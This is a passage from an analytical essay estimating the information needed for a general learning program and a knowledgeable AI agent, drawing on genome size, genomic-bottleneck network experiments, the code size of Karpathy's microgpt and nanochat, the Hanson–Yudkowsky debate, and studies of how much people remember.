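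| Nielsen | 31 MB, with 16 MB for the brain | letters that differ from a chimpanzee's | the brain's half |
| Laud and colleagues | about 4 MB | size of a file | a reader who has the reference genome |

No measurement supports attributing half to the brain. Many genes work in several organs, so it isn't clear how to divide them between the brain and the rest of the body.

### The cell as decoder

A genome does nothing by itself. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers objected that the brain's design is not in the genome. The genome holds molecular tools and rules for when to use them, and the brain emerges as billions of cells respond to one another. "The genome is not the program; it's the data", he wrote, and the program is the organism's development. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* is more cautious: a gene "codes for"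 a protein only if the conditions around it are normal.

Kurzweil replied that his argument was about information, and that he had never proposed using the genome to work out how the brain works. Myers answered, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), that the information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts. For instance, counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information it takes to write Microsoft Word.

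We can separate what is right in this from what isn't by writing the decoder into the bound:

K(learner) ≤ G + D + c.

Here G is the length of the genome in bits, D is the length of a description of everything that reads it, and c is the small constant for the programming language. Myers is right that the sum should include D, which Kurzweil left out. But interactions between cells, however complicated, add to the description length only if they bring in information not already counted in G or D. Microsoft Word adds information that a description of the chip lacks, because programmers wrote it separately. The corresponding information for a brain is what it learns.

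D covers the laws of physics, the egg cell and the conditions in the womb. The laws are probably short. The egg is harder to estimate. The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so listing a 16-bit concentration for each protein would take 40 kilobytes, or 4 MB if done separately for a hundred regions of the egg. This is a guess at the scale, and it omits fats, sugars and membranes. An exact map of every molecule seems unnecessary, since eggs differ in such details and still develop normally. If that's right, D is smaller than G.

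However, this bound assumes unlimited computing time, because the program would have to simulate a growing body molecule by molecule. A usable program needs shortcuts, and these could take more space than the genome. Myers gives the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes of code. RHEB's function depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover this by experiment. A fast simulator might need separate rules for thousands of such interactions.

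The 2010 blog post *Complexity of Intelligence* accepts that simulating a brain would probably take more than 50 MB, but says that AI doesn't need such a simulation. The rarer intelligence is among possible DNA programs, the more bits it takes to specify an intelligent one. The post argues that an intelligent computer program should need about as many bits, unless DNA is unusually well suited to intelligence. DNA is well suited to making proteins and copying itself, but there's no obvious reason why it should make intelligence easier to specify.

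I find this plausible, but it isn't a proof. Chemical signals that spread through tissue may give a growing brain useful structure that a programmer would have to write out. But a program needs almost no code for exact copying and arithmetic, because the computer already provides them, and the parts of a neuron that seem most specialised for computing are proteins, which the genome already encodes.

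### Experience and the other organs

A brain also needs input from outside. Kurzweil had referred to the information in a brain before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella objected in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, movement develops by working against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. The genome therefore limits the information in a developed brain less than Kurzweil supposed.

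This objection is strong if we are estimating the size of an adult mind, but not if we are estimating the size of a learning program, which excludes the data it receives. The program is allowed the equivalent of a childhood, as long as its input is no more specially prepared than a child's. A child's input includes teaching from other people, who pass on knowledge that took many generations to collect. The genome is therefore no evidence that a small program would become competent without teachers.

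The genome includes DNA for other organs, such as the liver, and for the basic upkeep every cell needs. Counting this DNA makes the estimate too high, but the estimate is still a valid upper bound. Christmas and colleagues found that the most constrained genes are involved in tasks such as processing RNA and shaping the embryo, which a program running on a chip doesn't need to do. Some of the brain's design controls things like vomiting, which an artificial learner could also do without.

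With unlimited computing time, a general learning program of well under a gigabyte almost certainly exists, and one of under 200 MB probably does. With realistic computing time, similar sizes are plausible but unproven. The genome supports an estimate of 10 MB only if the part of the design that matters for learning makes up no more than about 5 to 17 per cent of the functional DNA. That could easily be true, but nobody has measured it. The genome also gives no lower bound on the program's size, because the design that evolved need not be the shortest.

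The size of the genome does not limit the size of an adult mind. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that listing the connections of the human cortex might take at least 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. That is about 160,000 times the size of the genome. Some of those connections hold what the person has learned, and others may be accidents of growth that an equally capable mind would not need.

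### One learning method or many

How much design a learner needs depends partly on whether the brain has one learning method or hundreds. Kurzweil pointed out that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times. A genome has to describe a repeated module only once. Novella replied that each repetition connects differently to the rest of the brain, and Myers replied that no two neurons are quite alike. But Myers said the genome doesn't specify those individual differences, so they don't add to the genome's size.

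Nielsen describes an experiment that supports the idea that different parts of the cortex share a common method of learning. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's team reported that they had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. In the visual cortex, small groups of neurons each respond to one orientation, and together they form an orderly map. A similar but messier map appeared in the rewired auditory cortex. The team also trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights from different directions. This suggests that the input determines much of what a piece of cortex becomes. Nielsen warns that the tests covered only very crude vision. The experiment also compared only two sensory areas, so it provides little evidence about planning or language.

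People can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed while the brain was evolving. A learning method that works on such unfamiliar material can't rely on much built-in knowledge of each subject.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held the opposite view. His book *The Society of Mind* explains intelligence as the work of many simple but very different processes. "The trick is that there is no trick", he wrote. He later pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of them linked to particular mental abilities. Nielsen adds evidence from traits found in every culture, including music, dance, pronouns and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Nielsen still doesn't find the case for Minsky's view compelling, because different regions could result from the same underlying principles, much as gravity explains the different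 movements of planets and comets. But he doubts that anyone will find an intelligent program of under a thousand lines.

Minsky's view doesn't rule out a program of a few megabytes. If the brain used 500 separate mechanisms, a 10 MB program would have 20 kilobytes for each, or about 500 lines of code. A learner could be far too complicated for one elegant principle to explain and still be small compared with a language model.

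### Passing a network through a small genome

Many animals can do difficult things almost from birth, so they need more than a general learning method. A spider, for example, builds its web with little practice. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that brains start with a lot of innate structure, which evolution has had to encode in a small genome. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) summarises his view as a criticism of AI methods that learn everything from data. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to list all its neural connections. A table of the connections between its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome has room for 200 million. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to contain rules for making them.

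Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested how well such rules can work in artificial networks. They gave each neuron in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller "genomic" network calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting strengths, and then used the small one to regenerate the large one. For handwritten digit recognition, they repeated this cycle 500 times, then tested the regenerated network before any further training.

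| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct with ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections would get about 10 per cent right on either task. For the digits, the 322-fold compression left 1,973 parameters, or about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured more than the general spread of connection strengths. On the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters played almost as well from the start at about 3,500-fold compression.

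These ratios are high partly because the original networks were larger than necessary. Recognising digits doesn't require 636,010 parameters, and the researchers note that other methods can also remove 90 per cent of a network's parameters with little loss. The gap between the human genome and the cortex is far larger than any of these ratios, and the cortex supports much more than one skill.

The results for learning were mixed. On the photographs, the compressed network started ahead, but then improved no faster than a random one that had reached the same accuracy. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random network. Compression worked better between two more complex tasks. A network generated from the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started with all the original parameters, although the genomic network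 that generated it was 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy.

They also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Without compression, it often found odd solutions, like sliding along on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the start, and it adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. A small genome may therefore favour simple solutions that still work when conditions change. But the small network held only the starting connections, not the learning algorithm, so the experiments don't show how much space a general learning method takes. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) comes closer to that question, because it tries to compress the rules by which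 connections change with experience.

Later work has varied how the small network generates the large one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that stores a range of likely strengths for each connection and picks one at random, which resembles the role of chance in a growing brain. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues built a network from copies of one module, adding a copy each time the task became harder. The tasks involved remembering up to 40 bits of a sequence, for example to tell whether the number of ones was odd or even. A small network generated the connections between modules, while the connections inside each module were the same in every copy.

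Training the connections between modules directly would take about 243,000 parameters for the 40-bit task with 80 neurons per module. The generating network needs only about 3,000, based on the sizes that Hamidi and colleagues give, and this number hardly grows as the task gets longer. The generated connections also withstood random disturbance better in networks with fewer than 60 neurons per module. These very simple memory tasks have a regular structure that suits a design made of repeated parts. Facts about the world are much less regular, so the same method is unlikely to compress an adult's knowledge nearly as well.

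## Counting the code of systems that learn

Software is easier to measure than a genome because anyone can count the bytes in a file, but it is hard to decide which bytes belong to the program. Karpathy's 200-line script *microgpt* is a good test case because it's short enough to account for every line.

### What microgpt contains

The script learns from 32,033 first names and then makes up new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". Leaving out blank lines, it divides roughly like this:

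| Part | Lines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Header and data loading | 18 | downloads and shuffles the names |
| Tokeniser | 5 | gives each of the 26 letters a number, plus one for the start or end of a name |
| Automatic differentiation | 39 | works out how a small change in each parameter would change the error |
| Settings and parameters | 17 | creates 4,192 random numbers |
| Network | 48 | turns the letters so far into a probability for each possible next letter |
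| Optimiser and training loop | 33 | adjusts the parameters, one name at a time |
| Generation | 15 | makes up new names |

At each of 1,000 steps, the network reads one name and predicts each letter from the ones before it. The error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the letter that came next. Giving all 27 symbols equal probability produces a loss of ln 27, about 3.3. The differentiation code works backwards from the loss to calculate how each parameter affects it, and the optimiser, a standard method called Adam, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37.

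The only part of the code specific to names is a limit of 16 characters, which Karpathy chose because the longest name has 15. He says the same script will learn city names or short poems if someone swaps the data file.

Line counts measure size poorly because they depend on how tightly the author packs the code. *microgpt* once had 243 lines, according to a remark by Karpathy quoted in *The Illustrated MicroGPT*. Bytes are better, and compressed bytes without comments are better still. Comments take up more than a quarter of the script's 8 kilobytes, and ordinary compressors typically shrink source code three- or fourfold, so about 2 kilobytes would remain.

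Even in this tiny system, the code is the smallest part. The data file takes up about 225 kilobytes, at roughly seven bytes per name. The trained parameters take up 17 kilobytes at four bytes each, twice as much as the script.

### Ten layers or a hundred

The network in *microgpt* has one layer, and a single number in the file sets this. With 10 layers it would have 31,840 parameters, and with 100 it would have 308,320. Changing 10 to 100 adds one zero, so the program grows by one byte while the number of parameters grows about tenfold. Judging the design by its number of parameters would therefore overstate how much more complicated it has become.

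The same is true of larger systems. Karpathy's earlier *nanoGPT*, which trains medium-sized models, has about 600 lines (Willison, 2023, in *nanoGPT*). His chatbot system *nanochat* has 8,304 lines and 333,989 characters, close to the 320 kilobytes estimated earlier. He compared the $100 model with "very young children", and said that spending $1,000 makes it much more coherent and able to solve simple problems in mathematics and programming (Fortune, 2025). The extra $900 pays for more computing and requires hardly any new code.

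The $100 model scores only about 32 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects where guessing gets 25 per cent. This score reflects what 334 kilobytes of code can do with four hours of training, and is very little evidence of what the same code could do with a million times more training.

### What the libraries and hardware add

*nanochat* uses the PyTorch library for differentiation and the optimiser, so some of the most important steps in learning happen in code that Karpathy didn't write. But *microgpt* does both without PyTorch, in about 50 lines. That suggests the essential part of the library is tiny and most of the rest is there for speed, convenience and other uses.

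But speed also matters. *microgpt* takes about a minute to train on a laptop. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each symbol, so training on 1,000 names of about seven symbols each takes about 180 million operations, or 3 million a second. Willison notes that *nanochat*'s cheapest model trains for four hours on eight H100 chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run uses about 4.6 × 10^19 operations. At *microgpt*'s speed, the same run would take about 500,000 years.

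Karpathy describes everything beyond his script as efficiency. He's right about the algorithm, but a practical learner needs that efficiency, so its size should include the fast routines it uses, though not the rest of PyTorch. A fair figure for *nanochat* is its own 334 kilobytes plus the part of PyTorch it uses, which is unmeasured but perhaps a few megabytes before compression. The count excludes the H100 chips because, although they are more specialised than a laptop processor, they are built for matrix arithmetic in general, and their design contains nothing about language or the world.

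### What a frontier training run adds

Karpathy lists what separates his script from a system like ChatGPT, and says that none of it changes the core algorithm. Some of these additions are part of the program, while others are knowledge that people wrote down but didn't include when counting the code. One way to tell them apart is whether a component would still be useful to a learner in a world with different facts.

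| Addition | Program or knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Code that spreads training over thousands of chips | program |
| Removing duplicate documents | program |
| Filtering documents for quality | knowledge, if people chose the examples of good writing |
| A vocabulary of about 100,000 word pieces | learned from the text, so only the code that learns it counts |
| Learning rates and other settings | a few bytes of program, found through many experiments |
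| Curated conversations that show how to answer | knowledge |
| Environments, meaning practice tasks with a way to score the result | mostly knowledge |
| Graders that score answers | program, knowledge or a whole trained model |

A programming environment might consist of some broken software, an instruction to fix it and a set of tests. The code that runs the tests is short and general, but the tests record what somebody knew about how the software should behave. If a company wrote 10,000 such environments at 5 KB each, they would total 50 MB, or 150 times the size of *nanochat*, and none of it would appear in the training code.

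Whether to count this material depends on the comparison being made. Children have teachers too, so it would be unfair to count every sentence that a person wrote toward the size of a learning program. But Hutter's warning about special methods hidden in the first batch of data applies here. If engineers write thousands of tasks because the learner fails at a particular skill, the tasks supply help that a better learner wouldn't need. A careful estimate would give two figures, one for the code alone and one that adds everything people made specially for the learner.

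The second figure is probably too high, because a learner doesn't absorb everything in its environments. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, so the grades from 10 million attempts contain no more than 1.25 MB, though the instructions can provide more information. When the grader is another trained model, the program is learning from something that may be gigabytes in size. Leaving the grader out of the count is reasonable if it acts as a teacher, but then the result shows only that the small program can learn from an expert.

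### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Cyc

Long before these systems existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI's ability would come mainly from its architecture, meaning its general design for thinking, or from the content it had accumulated. They argued on their shared blog in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the texts.

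Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart understood how much computers could help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. But within a few years he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few big ones. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applies the same idea to intelligence, which he sees as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general.

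Hanson also defended Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to type common sense into a computer as logical statements. Lenat's earlier program EURISKO had discovered surprising strategies and then stopped finding new ones. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge, and that people would have to write knowledge in by hand until a system had enough to read and ask questions on its own. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, though he admitted Cyc still covered only a small part of common sense.

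Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's statements weren't knowledge. He suggested replacing every English name in an AI with an arbitrary symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but it would get no information about apples or engineers from a statement linking one meaningless symbol to another.

In 2011 he used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's architecture is small. He said that human DNA holds about 750 MB, at least 90 per cent of it is junk, and the rest has to describe the whole body, so the brain's design must be simpler than Windows Vista. His figures leave at most 75 MB, which is within the range that more recent measurements support. He added that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people but can't do any science, so a modest change in design seems to have made an enormous amount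 of content possible.

Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, read the chimpanzee evidence differently. He argued that people pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they had learned. In his view, culture brings only small benefits until there is enough of it to build on, and then it grows quickly, which explains the difference without any great architectural advance. He predicted that future AIs would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

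The two views imply very different program sizes. The company behind Cyc claims it has 25 million statements, which at 40 bytes each would take up a gigabyte, a hundred times the 10 MB limit. But ten thousand of Hanson's small insights, at a kilobyte each, would just fit. The limit rules out his view only if people also have to type in the facts.

### Who predicted better

About fifteen years after the debate began, one reviewer read the collected texts and asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. On Cyc, he sided with Yudkowsky, since today's language models outperform it at nearly everything without using its database. On computing power, he sided with Hanson. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, but progress since 2012 has depended on more and more computing power.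 Hanson had also expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread between them, as happened when most of the field adopted the transformer, the type of network in *microgpt*. Overall, the reviewer judged that Hanson had probably done slightly better.

Other readers objected that this was too kind to Hanson. They thought his theory implied that deep learning couldn't work, because every skill would need its own engineering. His 2008 defence of Cyc supports that reading, since he argued there that people need to write the knowledge by hand. His 2011 summary supports the reviewer. In it, he said that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, praised the use of masses of data over elegant theories, and conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast.

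They also disagreed about what progress since then has consisted of. Some cited the transformer, a simple idea that mostly needed more computing power. Others pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred little things.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky separated how much an AI must contain from how much people must write. Language models contain a great deal, as Hanson expected, but they learned most of it from text that people had written for one another, which nobody had to translate into logic first. This supports Hanson on the size of a finished agent, because learned content takes up as much space as typed content. It also supports Yudkowsky on the size of a learning program, but that support weakens the more the learner needs hand-made conversations and environments, which bring back some of Cyc's method.

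### Program size and sudden progress

The underlying debate was about how suddenly AI would advance. If a complete learner fits in 500 lines of Python, one team might find the last missing idea and go from a weak system to a very strong one within weeks. If the learner instead needs gigabytes of handwritten content, no single discovery can add much, and progress comes in small steps from many groups that trade their work.

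One reply was that progress could be sudden or gradual whether most of the complexity is in the architecture or in learned content. A complicated architecture could bring sudden progress if nothing works until every piece is in place, or gradual progress if each piece helps on its own. If most of the complexity is in learned content, a learner might absorb 50 million books in a day, or it might barely run on the largest computers and might slow down as it learns more.

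This reply seems right to me about size alone. A program's size in bits doesn't measure how long it takes to find the program or how much computing it needs. The hours programmers must spend on each new subject would be a better measure of the speed of progress, and they can be few even when the trained system is huge.

### A short rule with a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, distinguish the code that defines a network from the parameters it learns, a distinction missing from the debate. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which researchers understand well, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of parameters, and although all of them can be inspected, nobody can explain how they tell a cat from a dog.

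Lillicrap and Kording explain this with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, nobody knows a short way to judge a position. Books of advice help, but however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter a lot. Lillicrap and Kording expect everyday knowledge to be more like Go, because much of it consists of unconnected details. For example, no general principle would let someone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. They also expect a system with many abilities to be harder to compress than one with a single ability, because it has to do everything the specialised system does and more.

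However, they use "compact" to mean short enough for a person to understand, a much stricter standard than a few megabytes. They report that researchers can't readily shrink networks for a standard photo-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, that is 400 kilobytes. Nobody could read such a network as a set of rules, but 25 of them would fit in 10 MB. A Go network such as AlphaZero also has a short description in principle, but that description is far too slow to use during a game.

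Facts about balloons have no such shortcut. A finished agent might still be small if adult competence requires only a few million such facts, but if it requires billions, the agent will be large no matter how short its learning code is.

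## Estimating how much a person knows

A finished agent has to contain everything it knows, so its size depends on how much a competent adult knows. Nobody can measure this directly in a brain, but researchers have tested how much people remember, listed what a speaker must learn about a language, and measured how quickly people take in information.

### Memory tests

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult retains about 10^9 bits from experience, or 125 MB. By coincidence, Turing had guessed the same figure for the imitation game. Merkle (1988) describes Landauer's method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer reanalysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they took a test, often with true/false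 or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Often a second group took the same test without having studied the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group had remembered rather than guessed. Landauer divided the amount remembered, in bits, by the time people had spent on the material. The result was close to two bits a second for pictures, words and music alike.

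Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe one way Landauer turned test scores into bits. He imagined that memory stores each picture as a random code. If the codes are b bits long and someone has stored N of them, a new picture matches one by accident with a probability of about N/2^b. If someone has seen 1,000 pictures and mistakes one new picture in ten for an old one, then 1,000/2^b is 0.1, and b is about 13. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item, and later experiments gave 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 for children aged four and six.

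These numbers are small because recognition is easy. The person sees the picture and only has to say whether it is familiar. Drawing it from memory would take far more than 13 bits, but most people can't do that.

At two bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person would gain 42 million bits a year, or 105 MB by the age of 20 and 370 MB by 70. Landauer also used measured rates of forgetting, which lower these totals. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

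The rate was measured in people studying something new. Much of a normal day is routine, so multiplying the rate by a lifetime probably overestimates what a person remembers. On the other hand, the tests left out skills such as riding a bicycle. When another researcher criticised the estimate in 1988, Landauer titled his reply *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*. The 125 MB therefore leaves out whatever a mind needs to use its memories.

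### Minsky's knowledge units

Minsky reached a similar figure by guessing how many separate things a person knows. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a 1968 passage in which he tried to classify his own knowledge. He thought nobody could find ten subjects with more than ten thousand links each, or a hundred things about which they knew a thousand things each. He concluded that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. He told unconvinced readers to multiply these figures by ten.

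By 2004 Minsky had raised his estimates further. Cyc and a similar project, OpenMind Commonsense, each had about a million entries at the time. He suspected that each would have to be at least ten times larger to match the knowledge of a poorly informed person, so he allowed 10 to 100 million "knowledge units", adding "whatever these are". At a few hundred bits each, he put the total at a few hundred megabytes, small enough for a CD-ROM. That total fits only the bottom of his range, since at 300 bits per unit, 10 million units take up 375 MB and 100 million take up 3.75 GB.

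At the same 300 bits each, the hundred thousand elements Minsky asked for in 1968 would take up 3.75 MB. His minimum rose a hundredfold between the two estimates, from a few megabytes to a few hundred, which shows how little constrains this kind of estimate. Cyc's later growth also counts against it. Cyc has grown well over tenfold, to a claimed 25 million statements, and still can't do most of what a poorly informed person can. Either people know more things than Minsky supposed, or a typed statement captures less than one of the things they know.

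### The size of a language

Knowledge of a language is easier to itemise than everything a person knows. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how many bits an English speaker has to learn by subtracting the learner's uncertainty at the end from their uncertainty at the start. For example, a learner who begins with 16 equally likely possibilities and ends up knowing the right one has gained 4 bits.

| Part of the language | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) | Basis of the best guess |
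|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 | 50 sounds at 15 bits |
| Word forms | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 553,809 to 40,000,000 | 40,000 meanings at 300 bits |
| Word frequencies | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 | 40,000 words at 2 bits |
| Grammar | 697 | 134 to 1,394 | the structures of 111 sentences |
| Total | 12,481,447 | 794,318 to 40,762,894 | |

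The best guess for the total is about 1.6 MB, with a range of 0.1 to 5.1 MB. Meanings make up 96 per cent of the best guess and 70 per cent of the lowest estimate. Everything else takes up about 60 KB, which is less than a short novel, according to the blog post *How much information is in a language?*

Word forms take so few bits because sounds follow one another in predictable ways. A statistical model that ignores context needs 43 bits for an average word, and one that uses the three preceding sounds needs 16. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that a better model would need about 10. To estimate how much people know about word frequencies, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. People were right 76.6 per cent of the time, which is roughly how accurate they would be if they sorted words into four frequency classes. Storing a word's class takes 2 bits.

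Their estimate for grammar is based on the number of ways to group the words of a sentence. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so choosing the right one takes 1 bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796, which takes 14 bits. The total for 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the main constructions of English, is 697 bits, or 87 bytes. Those 87 bytes specify only the correct groupings for the 111 sentences. A program would also need a way to group the words of new sentences.

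To estimate meanings, they pictured each one as a small region in a space where similar meanings lie close together. If the space has N dimensions and a width of R, and the region has a width of r, their formula for the information in one meaning is

(N/2) · log2(R/r).

Distances between words in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, gave 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. The paper uses 1 bit per dimension and 300 dimensions. Its formula appears to contain an error. The paper defines R and r as standard deviations, so the expression should be N · log2(R/r), which is twice as large. This correction raises the best guess for the whole language to about 3 MB and the upper bound to about 10 MB.

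The lowest estimate for word meanings, about 14 bits per word, assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. This is too low for a finished agent, because the concepts would also take up space.

The blog post describes the assumptions about meaning as unconvincing, with some reason. Three hundred bits might be enough to place "accordion" near "concertina" and far from "carburettor", but not to describe how an accordion makes a sound. Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out which words tend to occur together, what speakers imply, and how tone of voice and accents work. Their figure is a plausible size for a compact dictionary with some grammar, but fluent conversation would require more information.

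### Ten bits a second

Another way to set an upper limit on what a person knows is to measure how fast they take in information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of human performance from most of the past century and concluded that people process about 10 bits a second. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English carries only about one bit per character because most letters are easy to predict, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. One memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so the champion took in about 18 bits a second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second.

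The count includes only differences that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key a little harder does not. The measurements also vary more than the headline figure suggests, since reading is measured at 28 to 45 bits a second.

At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a 20-year-old would have taken in

10 × 57,600 seconds × 7,300 days ≈ 4.2 billion bits,

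or about 0.5 GB. At the fastest reading rate, it would be 2.4 GB. Zheng and Meister give a more extreme limit, in which someone learns at 10 bits a second day and night for a hundred years and still collects less than 4 GB. Landauer's two bits a second is a fifth of their rate, which makes sense, because he measured what people still remembered later.

However, the senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times as much as behaviour seems to use. Over the same 20 years, they take in roughly 50 million gigabytes. If the brain kept even one bit in ten million of this without our noticing, it would store another 5 GB, ten times the estimate for everything else.

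Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning from images takes very few bits. In one experiment, researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this takes log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general properties of images, such as the mix of colours, are much the same across the visual field, so an animal needs to learn them only once.

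This deals with the simplest regularities in images, but people also learn to recognise faces, wet roads and unripe fruit, which must take far more than a few bits. If Lillicrap and Kording's 400-kilobyte photo-recognition networks are representative, though, perceptual knowledge could be many times larger than Zheng and Meister's figure and still be far below 0.5 GB.

They add that nobody has convincingly explained how experience could shape the brain without passing through the 10-bit limit. Prediction is at least one candidate from machine learning. A network can learn by predicting its next input, without acting on or reporting it, and a brain might do the same with what it sees and hears. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei also objects that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from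 a trip. He accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, which matter more for a program without a body.

### Why the brain has so much more room

Estimates based on the brain's physical structure are far larger. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits for the strength of each, which gives 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 60 terabytes. According to Merkle, published synapse counts range from 10^13 to 10^15, so the true capacity could be ten times smaller or larger. The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at 10^20 bits by counting every nerve impulse in a lifetime, but that measures the information passing through the brain, most of which is not stored.

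Sixty terabytes is enough to record any possible setting of the synapses, but a person's knowledge can be much smaller, just as a one-terabyte disk may hold only 500 MB of documents. Many different settings probably produce the same memories and abilities, and a description has to specify only one. The brain may also spread each memory over many synapses, so that losing a few does little harm. Zheng and Meister think there is plenty of room for such inefficient storage, although they see little evidence that the brain keeps spare copies of whole neurons. For example, a small stroke in the visual cortex can destroy sight in part of the visual field.

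Landauer speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than they need to store their memories. If he was right, a finished agent might need many times 125 MB of capacity to make good use of 125 MB of knowledge.

Storing a person's experience instead of what they learned from it wouldn't avoid this. Half a gigabyte of experience, together with the innate design, might be enough to determine what an adult knows, but working through it again would take too long, as with AlphaZero's games. Estimates based on human memory don't show how much space the learned results need in a form that an agent can use immediately.

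### What a few megabytes could hold

At Landauer's rate, a person retains ten megabytes in less than two years of waking life. That is probably enough to hold the vocabulary and basic grammar of a language. If those take 3 MB, the remaining 7 MB could hold about 190,000 knowledge units of 300 bits each, which is nearly twice what Minsky asked for in 1968 but less than 2 per cent of his minimum in 2004. Ten megabytes could not hold everything an adult remembers, which would take 12.5 MB even if Landauer's estimate were ten times too high.

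General intelligence doesn't require all of an adult's memories, many of which concern old classmates, the way to the dentist or the plots of films. A farmer in Peru and an accountant in Norway are both generally intelligent, although they have few such memories in common. An agent needs the knowledge that competent adults share, plus enough to do skilled work, and nobody has measured how much that is.

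Landauer's rate gives a rough estimate of how much a person retains from professional training. If training for a profession takes 5,000 hours, a person retains about 36 million bits from it, or 4.5 MB. One profession and a language would fit in 10 MB, but ten professions would take 45 MB. Few people could practise ten professions, so the answer depends partly on whether the agent has to match one adult or do anything that some adult can do. An agent that learned as well as a person could start with one profession and study others when it needed them, though it would grow as it learned them.

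## Measuring how many facts parameters hold

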